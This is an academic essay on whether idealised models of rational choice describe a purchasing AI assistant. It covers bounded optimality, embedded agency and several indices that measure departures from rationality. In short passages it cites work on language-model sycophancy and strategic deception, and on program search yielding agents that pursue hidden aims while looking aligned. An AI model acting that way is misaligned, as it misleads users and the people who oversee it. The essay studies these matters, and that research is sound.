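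John Earman proposed that, whatever the justification for an idealisation, an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom as one that did well by this test. The model ignored relativity, although its electrons move fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativistic corrections, which refined Bohr's energy levels and gave Bohr's results again in the limit of slow electrons, so those results hadn't depended on ignoring relativity.

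Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a case from game theory in which limiting the agents changes the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. If unbounded agents play a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium also exists if the players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The conclusion that rational players must defect throughout therefore depends on idealising them as unbounded.

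Some philosophers think it unrealistic to demand that scientists remove their idealisations. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that modellers seldom build a model by simplifying a full description of reality, so they have no recorded steps to reverse. Luo and Chua concede that nobody has a complete representation of anything, but reply that removing some idealisations within a stated range of conditions can still justify using a model in that range. Sommerfeld's model of the atom, for instance, still treated the proton as having no internal structure. It is reasonable to demand this partial removal of idealisations from arguments about AI. An analyst can let the ideal buyer see only twenty offers, leave everything else ideal, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

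### Approximating a system and replacing it

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws a different line. An approximation, as he uses the word, is an inexact description of the target. An idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. He illustrates this with a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium, at a speed of

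v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where k is a friction coefficient. The first term alone, gt, is an approximation for the early part of the fall. Someone who goes on to talk about a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, has introduced an idealisation. If k is 0.1 per second, gt is 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten.

Suppose the assistant takes the cheaper of two same-day offers 97 per cent of the time. "It takes the cheaper one" is then an approximation, an inexact description of the assistant itself. The ideal buyer is an idealisation in Norton's sense, a separate agent that also takes the cheaper offer but has further properties, such as a ranking without cycles. Perhaps nobody has checked whether the assistant shares them. A transfer argument relies on these further properties because its conclusion is meant to go beyond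 what the description of the assistant already contains.

A good approximation may have no matching idealised system. Norton stretches a sphere of unit radius into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder is therefore a poor guide to long ellipsoids. He also lets a sphere grow in every direction. Its ratio approaches zero, but an infinitely large sphere cannot exist, because no point is infinitely far from a centre.

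The same problem arises when an assistant chooses what to buy. Suppose it reads n offers, whose utilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and takes the best. Its expected utility is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows and is 0.952 for twenty offers and 0.995 for two hundred. But no buyer can take the best of infinitely many such offers, because for any offer on the list there is a better one further down. However many offers the assistant has read, it can also expect to gain a little from reading one more, while an agent that has already considered every offer would gain nothing. The ideal agent is therefore a good guide to how well an assistant that reads many offers will do, but not to whether that assistant would benefit from being able to read more.

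### Distortions that cannot be separated

The Galilean and minimalist views both assume that modellers can separate a model's distortions from its accurate parts. Rice argues that they often can't. In the lattice gas model of fluids, point particles move along a hexagonal grid in one of six directions and change direction by 60 degrees when they collide. No real fluid has such parts or obeys such rules, yet physicists use the model to explain patterns of flow. Rice calls it a holistic distortion, because it misrepresents even the components and interactions that matter most.

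The assumption of free computation also removes more from the model than the time the assistant takes to decide. A buyer with free computation considers every offer, has a probability for every late delivery, and needs neither rules of thumb nor a shortlist. Much of what the assistant does is a way of coping with limited computation, so a model without that limit leaves out that behaviour too.

Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, is more optimistic. He thinks a well-constructed model isolates a factor whose effect stays the same when the modeller relaxes the idealisations. Boyle's law holds temperature constant and the combined gas law lets it vary, but a larger volume tends to lower the pressure under both. The analogous claim about the assistant would be that raising an offer's expected utility tends to make the assistant more likely to order it, whatever else influences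 the choice. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the axioms don't imply it, because they apply only to agents that satisfy them.

Rice justifies distorted models by appeal to what he calls universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour. Physicists can use a technique called renormalisation to show that most details of a fluid are irrelevant to certain kinds of behaviour, which explains why a crude model of the fluid works. Rice says the technique requires assuming infinitely many particles, while Norton argues that the results come from approximations and involve no infinite system. On either view, physicists have shown that most of the details don't matter to that behaviour. To defend the ideal agent in this way, someone would have to show that a lookup table, a person and a language model behave alike in the respect at issue.

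### When the agent departs from the model

Philosophers call a model normative when it serves as a standard for what it models. When the ideal agent is used this way, a cycle in the assistant's preferences counts against the assistant, whereas if a block doesn't slide as the frictionless plane predicts, the model is wrong about the block. According to Roussos, the user's purpose makes a model normative, so the same equations can be normative for a philosopher and descriptive for an economist. Similarly, an architect's model of a planned building becomes a standard for the construction team without any change to the model.

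A mismatch therefore doesn't settle which of the two is at fault. In *Idealisations in normative models*, Colyvan (2013) argues that so-called norms of rationality are very often just idealisations made for convenience, like the assumption that fluids are incompressible. In *Normative Models and Their Success*, Beck and Jahn (2021) conclude that, of the axioms of expected utility theory, only transitivity can confidently be called a norm. Philosophers still dispute independence. Completeness misdescribes agents who find two options incomparable, and continuity gives agents implausibly fine-grained preferences for mathematical convenience.

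Suppose the office has never said how much it would pay for lower emissions, and the assistant has no settled preference between a clean supplier and a cheap one. The assistant violates completeness, which requires it either to prefer one supplier or to be indifferent between them. On Beck and Jahn's view this needn't be a mistake, although it would be a mistake to have cyclic preferences among three offers, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

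It is puzzling that false assumptions about an agent can yield good advice for it. Beck and Jahn tentatively prefer the view that a normative model captures a pattern in verdicts people already have good reason to accept, and extends it to new cases. For example, a manager who is sure about fifty past orders could fit a utility function to them and use it to decide the next order. The advice would then have no more authority than the fifty judgements behind it. Another possible account treats a model like an argument, whose conclusion is justified if its assumptions are, but this runs into difficulty when some of the assumptions are only convenient.

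In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr defends the demanding norms themselves, mainly as norms for belief, and argues that they apply to real people even though real people fail to satisfy them. Carr analyses "ought" as depending on a ranking of possibilities and on the circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it's 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the speaker holds different things fixed in each. Similarly, the assistant ought to choose as the ideal buyer would and, given two seconds per order, it ought to take the cheapest offer that arrives by Friday. Carr adds that evaluations of limited agents depend on convention or context, so there may be no single fact about which limits to hold fixed.

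Carr also notes that moving closer to the ideal may not always be better. Suppose the assistant overestimates every delivery time by one day and also misreads its Friday deadline as Saturday. The two errors cancel out, but if an engineer corrects only the deadline, the assistant rejects offers that would arrive on Friday. If the engineer corrects only the delivery times, it accepts offers that would arrive on Saturday.

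Colyvan and Carr disagree about how many of the axioms are norms, but neither view lets us predict behaviour from a norm. An assistant that ought to have transitive preferences may still have cyclic preferences in every list it sees. Roussos criticises economists who justify transitivity as a norm and then use it to describe behaviour. He thinks they would do better to claim that people's preferences are approximately transitive, perhaps because transitivity is a norm. That explanation would apply to the assistant only if its training or instructions led it to notice and remove cycles. The office could test this by showing the assistant three of its own choices that form a cycle and asking it to choose again.

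### From satisficing to the best program for a machine

Other theorists have tried to include an agent's limits in their models. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real economic agents have limited time and ability to deliberate. He studied satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level.

Suppose the assistant reads a long list of offers one by one. Their utilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the time spent reading each offer reduces the net utility by 0.02. With an aspiration level of 0.8, the assistant reads five offers on average and gets one with an average utility of 0.9, for a net utility of 0.9 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.80. An aspiration level of 0.7 would give 0.78, and a level of 0.9 would give 0.75. Always reading twenty offers and taking the best would give only 0.952 − 0.40 = 0.55. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge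 that theorists have calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems. They object that this work did not allow the agent's structure to vary, and that Simon's approach produced no general account of how a limited agent should be built.

A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant. No real agent can do this except in trivial environments, because computation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computation and action for each decision, but choosing that combination also takes computation and is often harder than the original problem.

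Their own proposal is to optimise over programs. Let V(f, E) be the expected utility of a way of behaving f, in a set of environments E with given probabilities. The perfectly rational agent has the behaviour

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where argmax picks out whatever makes V largest, and f ranges over every possible behaviour. Now let M be a machine and L_M the finite set of programs that it can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

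l_opt = argmax_(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E).

A bounded optimal agent runs the best program for a given machine and environment. For example, only finitely many chess programs fit into a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is a standard that some program always meets.

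A numerical example of Russell and Subramanian's can be adapted to show why a bounded-optimal program may stop searching early. Suppose the assistant has three ways to search a catalogue. A quick search takes two seconds and finds an offer worth 0.2, a medium search takes five seconds and finds one worth 0.5, and a thorough search takes seven seconds and finds one worth 0.7. The sale closes at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the assistant gets nothing if it has found no offer by then. The expected values are

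- quick: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- medium: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- thorough: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

No sequence of searches does better than 0.25, so running the medium search and then placing the order is bounded-optimal. In three cases out of ten, the sale stays open for more than seven seconds and the assistant misses a better offer, but no program for that machine would have done better on average.

The best program also depends on the machine. If the machine runs twice as fast, the thorough search takes 3.5 seconds and has an expected value of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The medium search now has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the assistant should search thoroughly.

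Bounded optimality can account for some sensitivity to the order in which offers are listed. If the order carries no information and the assistant has time to read only twenty offers, the first twenty are as good as any others. A program that reads those twenty can therefore be optimal even though its purchases depend on the order. In a different environment, where suppliers can buy the top places, it may do worse than a program that reads twenty offers at random.

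The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned a similar idea into a method for studying people, called resource-rational analysis. The researcher states the problem a mind has to solve, assumes a set of mental procedures and the time and effort each one takes, and works out which procedure best balances accuracy against them. The researcher then compares that procedure's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. Lieder and Griffiths use the method to explain anchoring, in which people estimating an unknown number often start from a figure at hand and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and helps less than the one before, it makes sense to stop short. The method is informative when estimates of time and effort from one task predict behaviour in another, because a researcher who is free to choose new estimates for every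 task can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

Weirich relaxes the normative theory's idealisation that agents can evaluate options without effort, however many considerations they involve. His agent can process only a limited number without effort, so it considers only the consequences that distinguish one option from another. The office's rent is the same whichever supplier gets the order, so leaving it out can't change the ranking. But Weirich still assumes that identifying the relevant considerations takes no effort. Identifying them may be the hard part for the assistant, since it has to notice that one supplier's price excludes delivery before it can take the difference into account.

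### An agent inside its environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, raise a problem that limiting an agent's resources doesn't address. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through a screen and acts on only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of material, and can change herself.

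Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the formal counterpart of Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of these environments can contain it. Making Alexei slower or more forgetful doesn't turn him into Emmy, because he would still be outside the game. Russell and Subramanian's bounded agent is also outside its environment, because they define the environment's next state as depending only on its current state and the agent's action.

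Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to show how self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. An agent that cares only about money can take either five dollars or ten. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing. It then takes the five, which makes the proven statement true, because in logic "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" holds automatically when the agent doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, an agent of this design that searches for long enough will find such a proof and will always take the five. More computation leads to this error, so a shortage of computation can't be the cause.

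How much this objection matters depends on which conclusion someone wants to transfer. For a routine order, the purchasing assistant is much like Alexei, since it receives a list through one channel and sends an order through another. It is more like Emmy if a supplier runs a copy of the same language model to predict its choices, or if the assistant is buying the servers it will run on. Designers could extend the definition of bounded optimality to cover the supplier's predictions by letting the environment respond to the whole program, since they compare programs from outside. But this wouldn't help an agent that has to work out for itself what would happen if it chose differently.

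### Exact choices from wrong beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes an AI system's shortcomings to its beliefs. Its agent has a utility function and a set of models of how its actions lead to consequences. The set is misspecified if it contains neither the true process nor models arbitrarily close to it. The agent adopts whichever models best fit the data its own behaviour generates, then chooses an action that maximises expected utility according to those models. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it produces data that support a belief that in turn justifies the action.

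Suppose supplier A charges €40 and delivers on time in 60 per cent of cases, while supplier B charges €45 and does so in 90 per cent. On-time delivery is worth €30 to the office. A's expected net cost is 40 − 0.6 × 30 = €22 and B's is 45 − 0.9 × 30 = €18, so the assistant should order from B. But suppose the assistant can represent only a single on-time rate for all suppliers. It orders from A, observes a rate of 60 per cent, attributes the same rate to B, and concludes that A is better because it is €5 cheaper. Ordering from A is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If on-time delivery were worth €300, the mistake would cost the office much more, but the assistant would still choose A because it treats both suppliers as equally reliable.

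Xu and colleagues use this framework to explain sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and strategic deception in language models. They argue that larger rewards or penalties may not remove these behaviours, and that developers should change what the system can believe. They report that experiments on six model families reproduced the patterns they had derived.

The framework drops the assumption of accurate beliefs but keeps exact maximisation. Its main result on learning assumes an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose actions become optimal, given those beliefs, in the long run. A language model with fixed weights learns from its past orders only if their results appear in its input. The match with experiments is some evidence for the theory, but a system that maximises nothing could show the same pattern. For example, the assistant's preference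 for the first offer would be rational if it believed that search tools list the best offers first. An analyst could test this by telling it that the offers are listed in random order. If the preference remained, the analyst could still defend the theory by supposing that the assistant didn't believe the statement, which would make the theory hard to refute.

### Optimal for which limits?

With bounded optimality, premise 2 of the transfer argument becomes the claim that the assistant resembles the best program for its machine, rather than an ideal buyer. This is an improvement, because such a program exists and has limits like the assistant's. But developers don't find a language model's weights by comparing every program that the hardware could run. They adjust the weights step by step for as long as their budget allows, using an objective and data that may not match what the office needs.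 Russell and Subramanian proved their results for simple machines that run a few decision procedures in sequence, and they admitted that they couldn't yet name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through a rich space of programs can find one that pursues an aim of its own and has an incentive to look well aligned. The weaker claim that the assistant is near-optimal for its machine would also need evidence.

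The analyst also has to decide what counts as the machine. If M is the hardware alone, L_M includes every set of weights that fits into memory, and the assistant is almost certainly far from the best. If M also includes the weights, only the instructions and settings can vary, and some other wording might well produce better orders. If M includes the weights, instructions and settings, only one program remains, and the assistant is bounded-optimal by definition. This version of the claim is empty, because any program would qualify, even one that places orders at random.

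To avoid this, the analyst can set the limits independently, before looking at any orders, for example by measuring how long the assistant takes to read an offer and how much text its model can take in at once. Bounded optimality then makes predictions that can fail. If the assistant has time to read only twenty offers, ignoring the twenty-first may be reasonable. But if it still favours the first offer when the list contains only two, a lack of reading time can't be the reason.

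## Whether degrees of rationality can be measured

An assistant that is neither an ideal buyer nor the best program for its machine might still be close to ideal. A transfer argument could then run: the ideal buyer does X, the assistant is nearly ideal, so it will nearly always do X. For this to work, there must be some sense in which an agent can be nearly rational. Nguyen and Frigg doubted that anyone could easily put a number on rationality, and their doubt can be developed into a sceptical argument:

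1. To say how close an agent is to the ideal, we need a scale to place it on.
2. Real agents depart from the ideal in several ways at once. An assistant may have cyclic preferences, violate independence and also hold probabilities for late delivery that don't add up.
3. Nothing in rational choice theory fixes how much of one departure is as bad as a given amount of another.
4. So no number says how rational an agent is, and "close enough to ideal" has no clear meaning.

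Premise 3 is plausible because an agent either satisfies an axiom or doesn't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that satisfy all four of their axioms, and it doesn't measure how far an agent that fails one of them falls short.

### What kind of scale

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a natural zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another. Utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem form an interval scale, since a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a.

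Different claims about rationality require different scales. "The new assistant is more rational than the old one" requires only an ordering, "this update helped more than the last one" requires an interval scale, and "it is half as irrational as before" requires a ratio scale. Calling an assistant close enough to ideal requires an ordering, a cut-off point and a reason for putting the cut-off there. Premise 1 therefore requires less precise measurement than it may seem to, but even an ordering may be impossible when one departure from the ideal shrinks and another grows.

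Indices of rationality exist, so the sceptic's conclusion is false if it means that there are none. An inconsistency index is a formula that turns an agent's violations of the axioms into one number, and the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) cites thirteen works on measuring such violations. The conclusion could also mean that several indices exist and none is privileged. Echenique (2021) comes close to this in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* when he suggests that people may be irrational in too many ways for a single number to capture. Nguyen and Frigg's remark fits this second reading better, since they spoke of a difficulty.

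A third possible meaning is that nobody has validated an index of rationality for deployed AI systems by showing that a system's score predicts its other behavior. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) make a related complaint in *(Ir)rationality in AI*. They find no unified definition of a rational agent in AI research, and they argue that language models appear irrational because researchers evaluate them by metrics that differ from the goals the models were trained for.

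### Three indices for shoppers

Most indices of rationality come from the theory of consumer demand, in which an analyst observes what someone buys at various prices. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the first over the second, and the preference is strict if the second would have cost less. The shopper violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another and the shopper also reveals a strict preference for the last bundle over the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they can all be explained by a single utility function under which any bundle can be improved by a slight change.

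GARP gives only a yes or a no. Afriat softened it with a number e between 0 and 1, so that buying xᵏ reveals a preference over xˡ only if

e·(pᵏ·xᵏ) ≥ pᵏ·xˡ.

When e is 1, this is the original test. A lower e ignores comparisons where the rejected bundle would have saved the shopper little. Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest e at which no violation remains (strictly, the least upper bound of such values), so a fully consistent shopper scores 1.

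The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is the share of purchases in the largest subset that satisfies GARP. If an analyst has to discard two purchases out of twenty to make the rest consistent, the index is 18/20 = 0.90.

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, ask instead how much money someone could extract from the shopper. If the shopper buys x at prices p and x′ at prices p′, and could have afforded the other bundle each time, a trader can buy each bundle at the other's prices and resell it to the shopper. The trader's profit is p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x). For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index is the profit as a share of spending:

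MPI = Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ·xᵏ,

where both sums run over the cycle and the first bundle follows the last.

They applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the index was centred around 6 per cent of food spending, or about $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of that size, although their test tends to reject the hypothesis of rationality too rarely. In an early version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they concluded that by their measure most households "are close to being rational". Here that means the households would lose little money to this sort of trader, so the statement has the clear meaning that the sceptic thinks such statements lack.

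### Two agents that change places

Two agents each make ten choices, two in each of five separate markets. Every market sells two goods, and each agent spends a budget of 30, first at prices (2, 1) and then at prices (1, 2). Where an agent makes no mistake, it buys more of whichever good is cheaper, choosing (7, 16) and then (16, 7). Each bundle would have cost 39 at the other's prices, which is over budget, so these choices contain no violation.

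Agent A makes a mistake in one market. It chooses (13, 4) and then (4, 13), each time buying mostly the more expensive good, and the bundle it rejected would have cost only 21. Agent B makes mistakes in three markets, but they are small. It chooses (10.3, 9.4) and then (9.4, 10.3), and the bundle it rejected would have cost 29.1.

Afriat's index must be low enough to remove the violations in every market, so the market with the worst violation determines it. The index is 21/30 = 0.70 for agent A and 29.1/30 = 0.97 for agent B. To make the data consistent, an analyst must discard one of A's choices and three of B's, so the Houtman-Maks index is 9/10 for A and 7/10 for B. B is therefore more rational than A by Afriat's index but less rational by the Houtman-Maks index.

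Like Afriat's index, the money pump index rates A as worse than B. A trader can take 9 + 9 = 18 of the 60 that A spends in the bad market, or 30 per cent, but only 1.8 of the 60 that B spends in each of its bad markets, or 3 per cent. An analyst still has to choose how to combine the results for several cycles, and the choice can change the ranking. If B's rejected bundles had cost 26, A would still be worse on average, at 30 per cent against 13. But a trader could then take 8 from B in each of three markets, for a total of 24 against A's 18, so B would be worse by the total. Echenique and colleagues report means and medians for each household. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, shows that these are computationally hard to calculate. A household with 26 purchases has about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

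The sceptic's premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. A and B violate the same axiom and no other, yet it is still difficult to decide how many small violations are as bad as one large one. The difficulty therefore arises even without comparing different kinds of violation, such as cycles and incoherent probabilities.

Two indices that both use money can also disagree. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, a shopper faces prices (10, 0.1), (0.1, 10) and (1, 1), and the three purchases form a cycle. In the first two, the rejected bundle costs as much as the chosen one. In the third, the shopper pays 1 when the rejected bundle costs 0.01. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the cycle at the first two purchases, so Afriat's index is 1, a perfect score. A trader exploiting the cycle would make 0.99 on spending of 1.2, so the money pump index is 0.825. The indices differ because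 Afriat's counts only the smallest proportional saving in each cycle, while the money pump index adds up the savings from every purchase in it.

### What an efficiency of 0.8 means

Afriat's index is the most widely used of these measures, and researchers often say that a shopper who scores 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of their income. Echenique's counterexample is a shopper who makes two purchases that cost 1 each and scores 0.8. If each bundle had been bought at the prices of the other purchase, one would have cost 0.8 and the other 0.5, so the shopper could have bought the same goods for 1.3 instead of 2, saving 35 per cent. The waste also cannot be a loss of utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function fits the shopper's choices.

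Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful reading. If the index is 0.8, there is a utility function under which, at each purchase, the shopper could not have got more utility than the chosen bundle gives while spending 20 per cent less. They "do not see any interpretive difficulties with this index". Their reading gives the number a definite meaning, and Echenique recommends their wording. But Polisson and Quah also note that the index can be seen as just one way of combining a separate efficiency coefficient for each purchase into a single score, so giving it a precise meaning doesn't show that it is the right measure of rationality.

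Echenique also argues that Afriat's index can rank people wrongly. His shoppers switch between two sets of preferences, and he treats the distance between the two as a measure of their irrationality. In an example with four goods, shoppers spend only on the first two under one set of preferences and only on the last two under the other. With prices of (2, 3, 1, 1) and then (1, 1, 2, 3), a shopper who divides spending 60–40 within each pair scores 0.43 on Afriat's index, and one who divides it 90–10 scores 0.48. The index therefore rates the 90–10 shopper as more rational, even though that shopper's two sets of preferences are further apart (1.64 against 1.04, measured by the squared differences between spending shares).

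This example is weaker than it looks, because the conclusion that Afriat's index gets the order wrong also depends on a choice of measure. Echenique calls his choice of distance arbitrary but reasonable. If we add up the absolute differences in spending shares rather than the squared differences, both shoppers score exactly 2 and are equally unstable, since in both cases the two sets of preferences have no good in common.

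His other example avoids the problem. Two shoppers have the same two sets of preferences, but one uses the second set once in ten purchases and the other uses it every other time. Both score 0.8. Most people would call the steadier shopper more rational, but no way of measuring the distance between preferences could give them different scores, because the distance is the same for both.

Researchers also treat equal differences in the index as equally important, for example when they fit a straight line relating it to income. Echenique's shoppers show why this is risky, since a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 can reflect a very different change in stability than a rise from 0.80 to 0.85. The cut-off for calling someone rational is also a convention, and the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

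### An index derived from axioms

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, offer the most direct reply to the claim that no index is privileged. They list conditions that a good index should meet and prove that only one index meets them all. Their swaps index applies to choices from finite menus. Let f(M, a) be the share of observations in which the agent faces menu M and chooses a. For a strict ranking P of all the options, count how many options on the menu rank above the chosen one, then look for the ranking that makes the average count as small as possible:

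I = min over P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a).

An agent that always chooses the top option of a single ranking scores 0. The ranking that achieves the minimum is also an estimate of what the agent prefers.

Suppose an assistant sees every menu that can be made from four offers, equally often, and follows one ranking in 99 per cent of its choices. In the remaining 1 per cent, it sees all four offers and makes a mistake. If it picks the second-best offer, the swaps index is 0.01. If it picks the worst, three offers rank above its choice and the index is 0.03. The Houtman-Maks index can't distinguish the two mistakes, because an analyst has to discard 1 per cent of the data in both cases. Under Afriat's index, the worst choice might even count as the milder mistake, because that index depends on what the offers cost, which need not match how good they are.

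The theorem uses seven conditions. The index must be 0 exactly when one ranking explains every choice. It must change gradually with the data and be linear within regions that correspond to the possible rankings. When two sets of data are combined, the index must not fall below the average of their separate indexes. A small mistake on one menu must count the same however the agent ranks options that aren't on that menu. Renaming the options must not change the index. The last condition is disjoint composition. If two menus share only the option a, wrongly choosing a from the combined menu must count as much as wrongly choosing it once from each menu.

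Apesteguia and Ballester prove that an index meets all seven conditions if and only if it is a positive multiple of the swaps index. Such an index has a natural zero and an arbitrary unit, so it is a ratio scale. Anyone who accepts the conditions can therefore say that one set of choices is three times as inconsistent as another, and premise 3 of the sceptical argument is false for data of this kind.

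But the office has reasons to reject some of the conditions. One condition is that the names of the options make no difference, so choosing an offer that is one cent too expensive counts as much as choosing one that is €1,000 too expensive, if each is the second-best on its menu. Under disjoint composition, picking the worst of twenty offers counts as much as nineteen separate mistakes between two offers, even if one careless reading of the list caused it. Apesteguia and Ballester change the conditions to obtain other indices, including one that drops the requirement about names, and versions of the Houtman-Maks index and of Varian's modification of Afriat's index. Their theorem helps by replacing a dispute about weights with one about conditions, which are easier to argue about, but rational choice theory doesn't select the conditions either.

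### Incoherent probabilities

An agent's beliefs can also be inconsistent. An assistant might be willing to pay €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if a part arrives on time, and €0.60 for another that pays €1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends €1.20 and gets back €1 whether or not the part arrives on time. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. They call an agent's probabilities coherent if those probabilities satisfy the laws of probability, and an agent that bets according to coherent probabilities won't accept a Dutch book.

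Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use the guaranteed loss to measure how incoherent an agent is. Bets a hundred times as large would lose a hundred times as much without making the assistant's beliefs any worse, so they divide the loss by the size of the bets:

rate of incoherence = guaranteed loss / size of the bets,

using whichever combination of bets gives the highest rate. They consider three ways to measure the size of one bet and two ways to combine the sizes of several. For the assistant's two tickets, with a guaranteed loss of €0.20, these give six answers:

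| Size of one bet | Add the sizes | Take the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| The stake, €1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most the assistant can lose on it, €0.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the other party can lose on it, €0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These differences can change how agents rank, as well as the unit of measurement. Compare the assistant with a second one whose only mistake is to pay €1.01 for a ticket that is certain to pay €1. When the measure is the sum of the sizes of the stakes, the second assistant's rate is 0.01 and the first's is 0.10. When the measure is the most that each assistant can lose, the second's rate is 1, because it is sure to lose the full €0.01 it has at risk, and the first's is 0.17. Schervish and colleagues tentatively conclude that stakes have better mathematical properties, but continue to work with all the versions.

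The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed measures of how far an agent's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. If c is the agent's set of probabilities and d is a measure of distance,

I(c) = min d(c, y), where y ranges over all coherent sets of probabilities.

The first assistant's probabilities are (0.6, 0.6), and no coherent pair is closer than (0.5, 0.5). The distance is 0.2 if we add the absolute differences and 0.02 if we add their squares.

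This approach counts every incoherence. The rate of guaranteed loss, with stakes added up, depends only on the worst Dutch book, so an assistant that makes the same mistake about three unrelated deliveries scores no worse than one that makes it about only one. But the choice of d brings back the problem of A and B. An assistant that assigns (0.7, 0.7) to one delivery has a distance of 0.4 in absolute differences and 0.08 in squares. One that assigns (0.6, 0.6) to each of three deliveries has distances of 0.6 and 0.06. The assistant with three small errors is therefore worse by absolute differences but better by squares.

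### Softmax choice and beta

A simpler candidate for measuring the degree of rationality is the number k in the noisy model of choice, which served earlier as a key for the ideal buyer. Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax model and usually write the number as β (beta). The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility. For two options, this gives the same formula as before. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent approaches an ideal one that never makes a mistake.

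However, how often an agent makes mistakes depends on how much its options differ in utility as well as on β. With β = 10, an agent chooses the better of two options 99.995 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 1, but only 52.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, if they differ by 0.01.

Another problem is that the fitted β depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap, so doubling every utility halves the fitted β and leaves every prediction unchanged. A β of 20 for one assistant therefore can't be compared with a β of 10 for another until someone fixes a common unit. A natural way to do so is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as in the spare-part example. But if the analyst then adds a much worse outcome, so that the old worst outcome moves from 0 to 0.9, all the old gaps shrink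 to a tenth of their size. The fitted β becomes ten times as large, although the assistant's choices among the old offers haven't changed.

Even with a fixed unit, an analyst may not be able to tell a small utility gap from a difficult comparison. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, choices between pairs from a finite set of options don't uniquely identify how hard each comparison is. An assistant that takes the better offer 73 per cent of the time might have a β of 20 and a gap of 0.05, or a β of 10 and a gap of 0.1. If hard comparisons lower β for only some pairs, the assistant doesn't have a single β.

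Softmax also misdescribes agents whose choices are predictable but cyclic. Suppose an assistant chooses offer a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with a probability of 95 per cent. If it sees each pair equally often, the best-fitting softmax model gives all three offers the same utility and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. These are the same predictions it would make for an assistant that chose by tossing a coin (β = 0).

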